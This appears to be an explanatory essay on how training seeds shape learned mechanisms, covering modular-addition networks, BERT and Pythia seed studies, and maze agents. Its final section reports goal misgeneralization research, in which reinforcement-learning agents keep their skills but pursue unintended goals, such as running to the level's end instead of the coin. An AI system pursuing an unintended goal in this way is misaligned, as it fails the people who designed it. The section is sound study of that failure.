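We can partly derive the prior over frequencies when the modulus is prime. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 59 keeps every sum correct, so 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 6 + 10 = 16. It also changes a circle's frequency, and the right multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. Relabeling the numbers doesn't change the distribution of random starting weights, so every frequency must have the same prior mass. A composite modulus breaks this symmetry, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that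 networks trained modulo 66 more often learned frequencies that divide 66.

The symmetry doesn't hold for S5 either. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned the four-dimensional "standard" representation and the "sign" representation, which tracks whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. They learned three others less often and never learned the six-dimensional one. They learned the standard representation much more often than standard-sign, which is also four-dimensional, even though Chughtai and colleagues found that standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights.

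Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, offer an explanation for why networks learn some representations more often than others. They found that the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for standard-sign. The size of an underlying set of vectors determines these numbers, and ranking the representations by that size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. This is close to what we would expect of seed counts if they measure a prior, because a property of the finished circuit predicts the count. But the explanation came after the counts, and a smaller circuit may also be quicker to learn.

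### How the share depends on the dividing line

The same runs can give very different seed shares, depending on how the mechanisms are described. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion from Chughtai and colleagues about how networks trained on S5 work. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into classes (cosets), such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place, and the network finds the answer by ruling classes out. Wu and colleagues later trained 100 networks on S5 and tested several descriptions of how they work. They showed that both earlier descriptions are true of the individual neurons but incomplete, and proposed a fuller one.

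| What counts as the same mechanism | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 |
| Each neuron uses one representation (Chughtai and colleagues) and sorts by cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 100 |
| Nothing found that departs from the fuller circuit (Wu and colleagues) | 55 |
| The fuller circuit yields a proof of at least 95% accuracy | 45 |

The share of seeds that learn the "same" mechanism is 100%, 55% or 45%, depending on the row. Some of the networks that departed from the fuller circuit also had higher loss and larger weights, so the condition that mechanisms fit the training data equally well may not hold here either.

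If we classify networks by the frequencies they use, the shares become useless as estimates of probability. Addition modulo 59 has 29 distinct frequencies, and there are 3,654 ways to choose three of them. Suppose each of ten networks uses three frequencies chosen at random, and seven are pizzas and three are clocks. The share of pizzas is 70%. The chance that at least two of the ten use the same three frequencies is about 1%, so almost certainly every combination that appears has a share of 10%, although its true probability is about 1 in 3,654.

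The two counts are consistent because a broad mechanism's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its versions. But the mechanisms in a comparison have to be equally broad. Comparing "clock with frequencies 3, 17 and 44" with "pizza" would make pizza look thousands of times more favoured, mainly because it covers thousands of frequency combinations.

Which division to use depends on what the researcher wants to predict. All these networks give the same answers to ordinary sums, but clock and pizza networks behave differently when damaged. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network failed completely at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. To predict the values of a − b at which a damaged pizza network will fail, we would also need its frequencies.

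### The same seed on a different machine

A seed doesn't always determine what a run learns. The number of processor threads changes the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round after every addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* tests how much this matters for grokking (delayed generalisation), using a language model with 11,856 weights that learns addition modulo 10. A run counts as having generalised if it ever reaches 70% accuracy on sums outside its training set.

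| Change, with everything else the same | Runs that generalised before | Runs that generalised after | Seeds whose result flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor thread to four | 74 of 300 | 81 of 300 | 49 |
| Ordinary processor to graphics chip | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 19 |

When the thread count changed, one seed's best accuracy fell from 80% to 0% and another's rose from 25% to 100%. But the changes in each direction nearly cancelled across seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the overall rate from one thread to four is −2.2 to +6.9 percentage points.

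At the observed rates, if each change amounted to drawing a new seed, about 115 of the 300 seeds would have flipped in the first test and about 25 of the 100 in the second. Compared with the actual flips, these figures show that the seed still had a good deal of influence over the result when only the thread count changed, and much less when the device changed.

This supports treating a seed share as a property of the training recipe, since the share survived a change that altered many individual runs. It also means a researcher who wants to study the circuit from a particular seed should save the trained weights, because rerunning the seed on another machine may give a different network. The experiment only separates runs that generalise from runs that don't. Its networks never arranged the digits in a clean circle, so the results don't show whether rounding can turn a clock circuit into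 a pizza circuit.

### Labelling larger models

In these small tasks, researchers know the mathematics and can check every input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer two ways to label hundreds of networks automatically. The first records which pair of inputs activates each neuron most, which shows whether the neuron's two shifts are equal. The second computes Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). This second method can mistake a circle with a small hole for a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have so far applied both methods only to modular addition.

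Wu and colleagues use proofs, a stricter check than the usual one of altering parts of a network and seeing whether its performance changes as predicted. They build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly, then calculate how far the real network can stray from it. If the gap is small enough, the explanation guarantees a minimum accuracy. The coset description gave no such guarantee for any of their 100 networks. The usual check supported the coset description even on a network where it could not be true. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the calculation may have overestimated the gap.

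Nobody has such a complete description of a large language model. Researchers often study these models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as percent signs. Researchers could then sort models by their features.

But a sparse autoencoder's results depend on its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the two feature lists as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its two versions were similar enough. For Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared. For the much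 smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,000 were. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were not just noise. One seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An autoencoder can therefore miss a feature that is present in the model. Suppose ten models all have some feature and an autoencoder finds it 65% of the time. A researcher who trained one autoencoder per model would report a seed share of about 65%, when the true share is 100%.

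Shorter lists, longer training and an older design that penalises the total activity of the features all increased the overlap. Earlier studies of GPT-2 using that design and shorter lists had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses. For a count across seeds, it would probably help to train several autoencoders on each model, because the disagreement between them would show how much of the difference between models comes from the autoencoders.

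## Repeating pretraining versus repeating only fine-tuning

Every modular addition network started from fresh random weights, so each run was a separate draw from the whole training recipe. Language models are usually pretrained and then fine-tuned, and a researcher can repeat both stages or only the second. Repeating only fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it only shows how results vary across fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model.

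### Two stages of chance

Write w for the weights at the end of pretraining, Q(w) for the probability that pretraining produces them, and Q(m|w) for the probability that fine-tuning from w ends at mechanism m. (The letter P already stands for the prior over random weights.) The probability that the whole recipe ends at m is

Q(m) = Σ_w Q(m|w) × Q(w)

This is the law of total probability. It averages the fine-tuning result over all the pretrained models the recipe could have produced, weighting each by its probability.

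Suppose a laboratory pretrains an image model on general photographs and then fine-tunes it on the red, eight-sided stop signs. Suppose also that 85% of fine-tuning runs learn the shape mechanism when they start from one half of the possible pretrained models, and 15% do when they start from the other half. Then Q(shape) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5. A researcher who fine-tunes one pretrained model a hundred times will get about 85 or about 15 networks that use shape. Either count gives an accurate estimate of Q(m|w) for that pretrained model but a bad estimate of Q(m).

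The spread of results splits in a similar way:

total variance = average variance within a pretrained model + variance between pretrained models

The second term divided by the total is the within-pretraining correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two runs fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It is 0 when the pretraining seed makes no difference and 1 when the fine-tuning seed makes none. In the stop sign example, the variance between the two kinds of pretrained model is 0.35² = 0.1225 and the total variance of a yes/no outcome with probability 0.5 is 0.25, so ρ is about 0.5.

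The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all share one w. Estimating Q(m) requires repeating the pretraining, and estimating ρ as well requires fine-tuning each pretrained model several times.

### Twenty-five BERTs

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training text, then fine-tuned each model five times per task. Each pretraining run took about 4.5 days on 16 TPU chips. They used the same architecture as McCoy and colleagues, so their results on MNLI and HANS come close to repeating the 100-run experiment with new pretraining.

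Sellam and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models. Some pairs differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while others differed in both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining | Agreement, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, trap pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Disagreement rises by about half on both the trap pairs (from 11.7% to 18.1%) and MNLI, though it starts much lower on MNLI. Accuracy on the trap pairs can also vary by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

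Their main case study measures gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence contains an occupation, and the researchers change only the pronoun's gender. They score how differently the system treats male and female pronouns for each of 60 occupations, then correlate those scores with the occupations' gender balance in US labour statistics. The correlation is 0 if the system's treatment of pronouns doesn't follow the labour market and near 1 if it follows it closely.

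Accuracy on these sentences hardly varied between the 25 pretrained models (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range must come from the second stage of training, since each pretrained model had only five coreference systems. Sellam and colleagues checked this by averaging the five scores for each pretrained model. The 25 averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages of five runs drawn at random from the whole pool, ignoring the pretraining seed. The variance of the real averages is therefore almost five times as large. Five is the maximum for groups of five, and reaching it would require identical results within every group. The two published figures are rounded too coarsely to give a precise value of ρ, but they imply that it is at least about 0.65.

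In a follow-up, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new coreference systems from each of five of the pretrained models. Four of these models then looked more alike than before, but the fifth still differed from them, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for one of the others.

The design also makes a high ρ likely. Sellam and colleagues froze BERT for this task and trained only a small network on top of it, so the fine-tuning seed could change little. That seed has more influence when fine-tuning updates all of BERT's weights.

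### Five pretrainings, twenty fine-tunings each

D'Amour and colleagues updated all the weights in their language experiments. They pretrained BERT Large, which has 340 million weights, five times with different seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, producing 100 fine-tuned models.

On one task, a version of the pronoun test, the correlation with labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. On a second task, sentence similarity, the researchers checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation there ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On both tasks, the models' ordinary test scores varied little and barely predicted the strength of the gender correlation.

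To see how much of the spread came from pretraining, D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic for each test. With 20 fine-tunings per pretrained model, F is 20 times the variance of the five group averages, divided by the average variance within a group. F should be close to 1 if the pretraining seed doesn't matter. It converts to the within-pretraining correlation by

ρ = (F − 1) / (F + 19)

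The table applies this formula to their published values.

| Score | F | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, same kinds of source as in training | 1.71 | 0.03 |
| MNLI accuracy, other kinds of source | 20.18 | 0.49 |
| MNLI pairs with spelling errors added | 25.11 | 0.55 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.16 |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 0.30 |
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 7.91 | 0.26 |
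| Accuracy on the pronoun task | 48.98 | 0.71 |

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that redoing the pretraining would make their models even more variable. These results support that conjecture, though the effect is small on HANS, their own test. A ρ of 0.16 means that models sharing a pretraining seed already show about five sixths of the total variance. Redoing the pretraining would therefore increase the standard deviation by only about 9% on HANS, compared with about 40% on MNLI pairs from other kinds of source.

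However, five pretrained models are too few to estimate ρ precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for ρ on HANS is about 0.03 to 0.67. The pretraining seed could be nearly irrelevant on HANS or the main source of variation, but the drop in agreement among the 25 MultiBERTs models makes the lower end unlikely.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models without fine-tuning, on a benchmark that measures whether a language model prefers sentences that match social stereotypes. The models' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in 2020, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. Some of the differences between fine-tuned models therefore probably exist before fine-tuning starts.

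These experiments measured how strongly each model shows a behaviour and did not sort models by mechanism. ρ therefore describes the spread of scores, and the split between pretraining and fine-tuning could be different for the share of seeds that produce a given mechanism. For example, if models divided sharply by mechanism and pretraining decided which one each model got, ρ would move towards 1.

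### What a hundred nested runs are worth

Runs that share a pretrained model are nested, and nested runs carry less information about Q(m) than the same number of separate ones. With k pretrained models and n fine-tunings of each, every run is correlated with n − 1 others. That multiplies the variance of the estimated seed share by

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would estimate Q(m) equally well.

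With 5 pretrainings, 20 fine-tunings of each, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 runs carry as much information as 100 / 10.5, or about 9.5, independent runs.

If 40 of the 100 runs end at the shape mechanism, a researcher who treats the runs as independent will calculate a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 30% to 50%. The correct standard error is about 16 points, which gives a rough interval from 9% to 71%. A seed share of 60% is therefore consistent with the runs, although the first interval would rule it out.

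More fine-tuning hardly helps. With 1,000 fine-tunings of each of the five models, the effective sample size is still just under 10, because it can never exceed k/ρ. Spreading the same 100 runs over more pretrainings helps a lot:

| Pretrainings | Fine-tunings of each | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 25 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

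The design in the last row is best only if pretraining takes no compute. If pretraining one model takes as much compute as R fine-tunings, the most informative design for a fixed amount of compute uses about √(R × (1 − ρ)/ρ) fine-tunings per pretrained model. For ρ = 0.5 and R = 100, this gives 10. When ρ is close to 1, so that the pretraining seed determines nearly all of the outcome, one fine-tuning per model is enough.

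The effective sample size also depends on the score. Given the values of ρ above, the 100 models of D'Amour and colleagues were equivalent to about 24 independent runs on HANS, about 17 on the pronoun gender correlation, and about 7 on pronoun accuracy.

Sellam and colleagues estimate the uncertainty without assuming a value for ρ. Their Multi-Bootstrap first averages the fine-tuning runs of each pretrained model, so that each pretraining counts once. It then randomly resamples the pretraining seeds and the test examples, both with replacement. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the average would vary with other seeds and test examples.

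The choice of what to redraw can change a conclusion. Sellam and colleagues tested whether a pretraining corpus with randomly swapped male and female pronouns reduces bias more when a model trains on it from the start than when it trains on it only at the end. Models trained on it from the start had a bias correlation 0.06 to 0.07 lower. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they redrew only the seeds, 0.053 when they redrew only the 60 occupations, and 0.132 when they redrew both, so the difference could easily be chance.

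### Fifty Pythia models

BERT is an old design that fills in missing words, whereas current chatbots predict the next word. The largest public set of repeated pretraining runs for next-word models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It repeats the pretraining of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, nine times each. Together with the originals, this gives ten seeds per size. The seed determined the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

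Most measurements were stable across seeds. On benchmarks where accuracy was better than guessing, models of the same size reached similar accuracy with every seed, and their accuracy rose at about the same point in training. Simple classifiers that predicted grammar, sentiment and topic from the models' internal activations also did about equally well for every seed.

Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, which van der Wal and colleagues define as runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on a benchmark. Both had 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. Statistics of their weights looked abnormal well before their scores fell, but nobody could have used this as an early warning because predictions of final performance became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

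Although accuracy was stable, the runs often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the first seed of its size using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular options, where chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. This disagreement doesn't show that the runs use different mechanisms, because small models get many questions wrong, and two models that are partly guessing will often guess differently.

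Other work suggests that the stability may not be general. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pretraining runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy varied greatly between seeds on most benchmarks, and the variation remained large when only the starting weights changed and the data order stayed the same. Accuracy was relatively stable on one benchmark, so the amount of variation seems to depend on the benchmark.

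### Stable pretraining, unstable fine-tuning

The Pythia models have also been used to test whether similar pretrained models fine-tune alike. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* fine-tuned the ten seeds at 160 million and at 410 million weights on facts about invented people. The training text stated which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For some people, it also included the question of which country they live in, with the answer. The test asked that question about the remaining people, so a model had to combine two facts it had only seen separately.

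The ten smaller models scored between 21% and 32%, and the ten larger ones, with 410 million weights, between 30% and 54%. Each score came from a single fine-tuning run, so part of the range could be fine-tuning noise. This noise is probably small compared with the range among the larger models. Two of the weaker ones scored 30% and 39% at first, and averaged 28% and 37% when the researchers fine-tuned them with four seeds. The two outlier runs may account for some of the range.

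The paper's main experiment uses much smaller models, which let the researchers repeat pretraining 278 times. Each model learned from statements about distances, angles and other relations between 5,175 cities, identified only by code numbers. Fine-tuning then taught the models a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. Each training example used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, and the test examples mixed cities from both groups.

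All 278 models ended pretraining with losses within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. The researchers set the threshold for real generalisation at 20.5%, just above what models reach when their pretraining never connected the two groups of cities. Of the 278 models, 216 missed this threshold, 47 passed it but scored below 30%, and 15 scored 30% or more.

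To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. An earlier grid of seven models with 14 fine-tunings each had given 89.9%, but they had chosen those seven to span the whole range from worst to best, which exaggerates the differences between pretrained models.

The seven-model grid still gives useful information about individual models. The two worst never scored above 10% in 28 fine-tuning runs, and the two best never fell below 31%. Only the three in the middle scored above the threshold with some fine-tuning seeds and below it with others. In the notation above, Q(m|w) for generalising was close to 0 for some pretrained models and close to 1 for others.

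The researchers also transferred the ability from one model to another. They continued pretraining a poor model while pulling its internal activity towards that of a very good one, and did the same during fine-tuning. The poor model's score rose from the floor to about 28%. Training it to copy the good model's outputs did not help. The transfer makes it unlikely that the link between pretraining seed and fine-tuning result is an accident of the test, though it's unclear which property of the internal activity matters.

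A pretraining seed sets a model's starting weights and its data order. The researchers combined the starting weights of ten models with the data orders of the same ten, pretraining a new model for each combination. A good model's starting weights did no better than average with other data orders, and neither did its data order with other starting weights, so a seed works well because of a chance combination of the two.

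### When there is only one pretrained model

Large models are expensive to pretrain, and a developer often has only one at full scale. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights for lack of computing power. They mention ten models with 7 billion weights that another group pretrained with different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public.

Such a developer can still learn a lot by repeating the fine-tuning. Q(m|w) is the right quantity for predicting what this model will do after another run of the same fine-tuning, and the nesting doesn't matter for that prediction. If 90 of 100 runs end at one mechanism, the next run will probably do so about 90% of the time, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The developer doesn't need Q(m) to decide whether to release a model fine-tuned from these weights.

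The count is much weaker evidence about the next model pretrained with the same recipe, or about which mechanisms the architecture favours. At ρ = 0.5, 100 fine-tunings of one model give about as much information as two independent runs. The value of ρ has to come from other data, because a single pretrained model gives no information about differences between pretrained models. The estimates in this section range from 0.03 to about 0.9, depending on the task and on how the researchers chose the models, so using one from another experiment is risky.

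If fine-tuning one pretrained model with different seeds produces both colour and shape networks, the recipe can produce both. But if all 100 runs produce colour networks, shape networks could still be common among models fine-tuned from other pretraining runs. In the experiment with cities, someone who started from one of the two worst pretrained models would have seen all 14 fine-tunings fail, although 62 of the 278 pretrained models met the threshold.

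Pretraining scores barely help a developer tell which kind of model they have. Of the 27 city models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 best after fine-tuning, about as many as a random choice would give. A simple classifier that tried to predict the new task's answer from each model's internal activity before fine-tuning did better. Its top tenth included 7 of the 15 best models but missed the other 8.

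A widely used model may also be unusual among the models its recipe would produce. The original BERT, which McCoy and colleagues used, did better than all 25 MultiBERTs models at detecting duplicate questions and worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues could not match its performance on all tasks with a single set of training settings, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in the recipe. Still, a seed share measured from the original BERT may not be close to the average over the models its published recipe would produce.

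Measurements of ρ on small models, where repeating pretraining is practical, may not carry over to the large one. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* reports that the predictions of larger models grow closer together across seeds late in pretraining, while those of smaller models never do. Measuring ρ on small models could therefore overstate how much the pretraining seed matters in the large one.

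## Maze agents that differ only by seed and pursue different goals

A small agent that learns to find objects in mazes can take under an hour to train, so a researcher can train hundreds of them. Each run starts from fresh random weights, so the researcher can treat the runs as independent draws, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a large model often has only one set of pretrained weights to start from. Differences between maze agents are also easy to see, because two agents in the same maze may walk to different objects.

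### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways such an agent can fail in a new environment. It may have a capability failure, losing its skills and getting stuck or wandering, or it may show goal misgeneralization, keeping its skills but using them to reach something its designers didn't intend. In the game CoinRun, one of their examples, the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

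Their formal definition requires low reward in the new environment and a path that looks goal-directed:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), where p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ|R) × η(R)

Here τ is the agent's path, R is a possible goal, and η(R) is the weight the researcher gives that goal in advance. The other term, p_dev(τ), is a similar average over fixed, goalless rules for choosing actions. In a small grid, an agent that walked competently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed under this test, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The weights η(R) are a prior over goals, but the researcher chooses them, whereas a seed count might estimate the network's own prior. The calculation is also impractical in larger environments, so most experiments check only where the agent goes.

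In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. The researchers report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, but the 89% measures how often the agent chose the gem, not how many seeds produced agents that prefer it.

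### A maze small enough to repeat hundreds of times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original code shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object remained visible, it was only one to four coloured pixels. An agent can hardly choose by shape from so few pixels, so the 89% is weak evidence that it preferred colour to shape.

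They built a simpler version to remove these differences. Every maze is 5 × 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent never has to pass through one object to reach the other. The objects have pure colours and shapes that remain recognisable after the shrinking, and touching either one ends the episode.

A training run took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, mainly because the agents needed less practice, so 100 runs take about 67 hours of GPU time instead of 4,000. The first agent trained in the new maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

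### Measuring preference and capability separately

Each agent ran through the same 1,000 mazes, none of which it had seen in training, and received two scores. Preference is the fraction of mazes in which the agent reaches a given object first. Capability is the average number of steps it takes to reach either object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. Both scores are needed because an agent that wanders at random and one that walks efficiently to the nearer object could each have a preference of 50%.

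The average number of steps can be misleading when an agent is efficient in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest. Such an agent could have an average of 200 steps and a median of 4, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek say this rarely happened.

In a 5 × 5 maze, an agent that wants only one object often walks over the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, and the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80%, rather than 100%, as full preference for one object and 20% as full preference for the other. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object.

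With 1,000 mazes, a preference near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so gaps of tens of points come from differences between the agents, not from the choice of mazes.

### One hundred agents trained on a yellow line

In the first experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. The results are plotted with one dot per agent, but the exact share of agents pursuing each goal is not given.

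Most of the 100 agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several were equally capable but had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost capability.

If we sort these agents by whether they prefer colour or shape, the share that prefers colour depends on whether the line is red or green, even though the agents are the same. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose has to do with how the agents receive colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, or channels, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. On a plain black background,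 the objects appear in these channels as follows:

| Objects in the maze | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem and red line | Gem and line | Gem only |
| Yellow gem and green line | Gem only | Gem and line |
| Yellow gem and blue line | Gem only | Gem only |

An agent that relies on the green channel will choose the yellow gem over a red line because the line isn't visible in that channel. A green line is as bright as the gem in that channel and also has the familiar shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that preferred the green line relied on the green channel and those that preferred the gem relied on the red one. On this account, shape matters mainly when both objects are visible in the channel the agent uses.

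The channels may also explain why so few agents chose the red line. The background textures are brighter in some channels than in others, which makes objects easier to find in some channels. If objects were easier to find in the green channel, most agents would have learned to use it and would then have missed the red line.

### Changing the background changes the split

To test this, the researchers replaced the textures with black and trained 100 new agents. The results for the red line and the green line were now much more similar. When the agents had to choose between the two, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, probably because they had learned to use both channels.

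On a black background, we can partly predict the split between agents that rely on the red channel and agents that rely on the green. The yellow line looks identical in both channels, and their random starting weights come from the same distribution. If the rest of the picture also looked the same in both, swapping the channels would make no difference to training, so the two kinds of agent would be equally common. The same kind of symmetry makes all frequencies equally likely in addition modulo a prime.

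The even split fits this prediction, but any training method that treats the channels alike would produce it, so it isn't evidence that training samples from the posterior. The symmetry is also imperfect, because the agents that preferred the red line lost some capability and those that preferred the green line didn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent caused this.

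They also tested the channel explanation on individual agents. If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because it relies on the green channel in both cases. Across the 100 agents, the first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75). This is good evidence that the channel matters, though it leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

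### Agents that don't fit the channel explanation

Agent-8894, named after its seed, prefers a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Its preference for green over red suggests that it uses the green channel, but the yellow gem shows up in that channel and the red line doesn't, so it should choose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned both colour and shape, and that shape has more influence on its choices.

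Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. They could find it only through the red channel, so the researchers expected no disagreement between seeds. But the agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

Choosing between channels can't be the cause here, so this may be the best evidence in the experiments of a real split between shape and colour. But some agents may have avoided the yellow line because it is also bright in the green channel, where no goal object had appeared during training. The same agents chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they avoided the unfamiliar colours, perhaps treating them as walls.

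### One agent in 512

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and looked for outliers by sorting the results and using clustering software.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. An agent that relied on the blue channel would behave this way, because yellow contains no blue, but nobody has checked whether this one did. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were red, green or blue. Agent-9510 was much less capable when the maze contained two white lines. Two agents had trained on a white line but didn't prefer it to a yellow one, apparently because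 they ignored the blue channel.

Agent-439 shows that a rare seed can produce a capable agent with an unusual goal, but it doesn't show that such seeds occur once in every 512 runs. A single case gives a very wide confidence interval, and the researchers found this one by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual. With that many measurements, some agent will probably be unique in some respect. Estimating the rate would require defining the unusual goal in advance and doing a new set of runs.

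### What counts as a goal

The researchers described the agents as preferring colour to shape, but the channel an agent used was the best predictor of its behaviour. They didn't consider that variable until they couldn't make sense of their results. Estimating the share of seeds that pursue a goal therefore requires finding the right variable first. With the wrong variable, the share can be reproducible on one test and still be useless for predicting behaviour on the next.

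The same problem came up in CoinRun. During training, an agent that moves right, one that heads for the wall at the end of the level, and one that heads for the coin all behave alike. Langosco and colleagues separated the first two by making the wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "move right" described its behavior better. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. So even one agent can contain two stand-ins for the coin, and its label depends on which part of the network the researcher looks at.

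A good variable should predict what agents will do in a test that was not used to choose it. The comparison of gems and lines across the 100 agents was such a test, and the channel predicted the results fairly well. If the researchers had looked only at the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they could have concluded that agents have a strong prior toward colour.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* found that image networks prefer colour to shape, even when both cues give the right answer on all the training data, and that this preference is stable across starting weights. It estimates that a network needs about 1,200 weights to represent the colour cue in the test images and 17,600 to represent the shape cue, and it argues that simple cues are common because they take up more of the weight space. This is a prior in the sense used here, but it concerns colour as a property of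 an image, whereas the maze agents seem to have differed mostly in which part of the input they used to detect colour.

### Later experiments on maze agents

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of goals for larger agents between 2024 and late 2026, leaving aside agents built on language models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought such experiments were infeasible on the most advanced models. The closest later work still uses small mazes and grids.

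Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects with various shapes and colours. They used only one seed per training recipe, so their results show how goals depend on the recipe but not how they vary between seeds when the recipe is fixed. They argue that having many similar recipes partly makes up for this.

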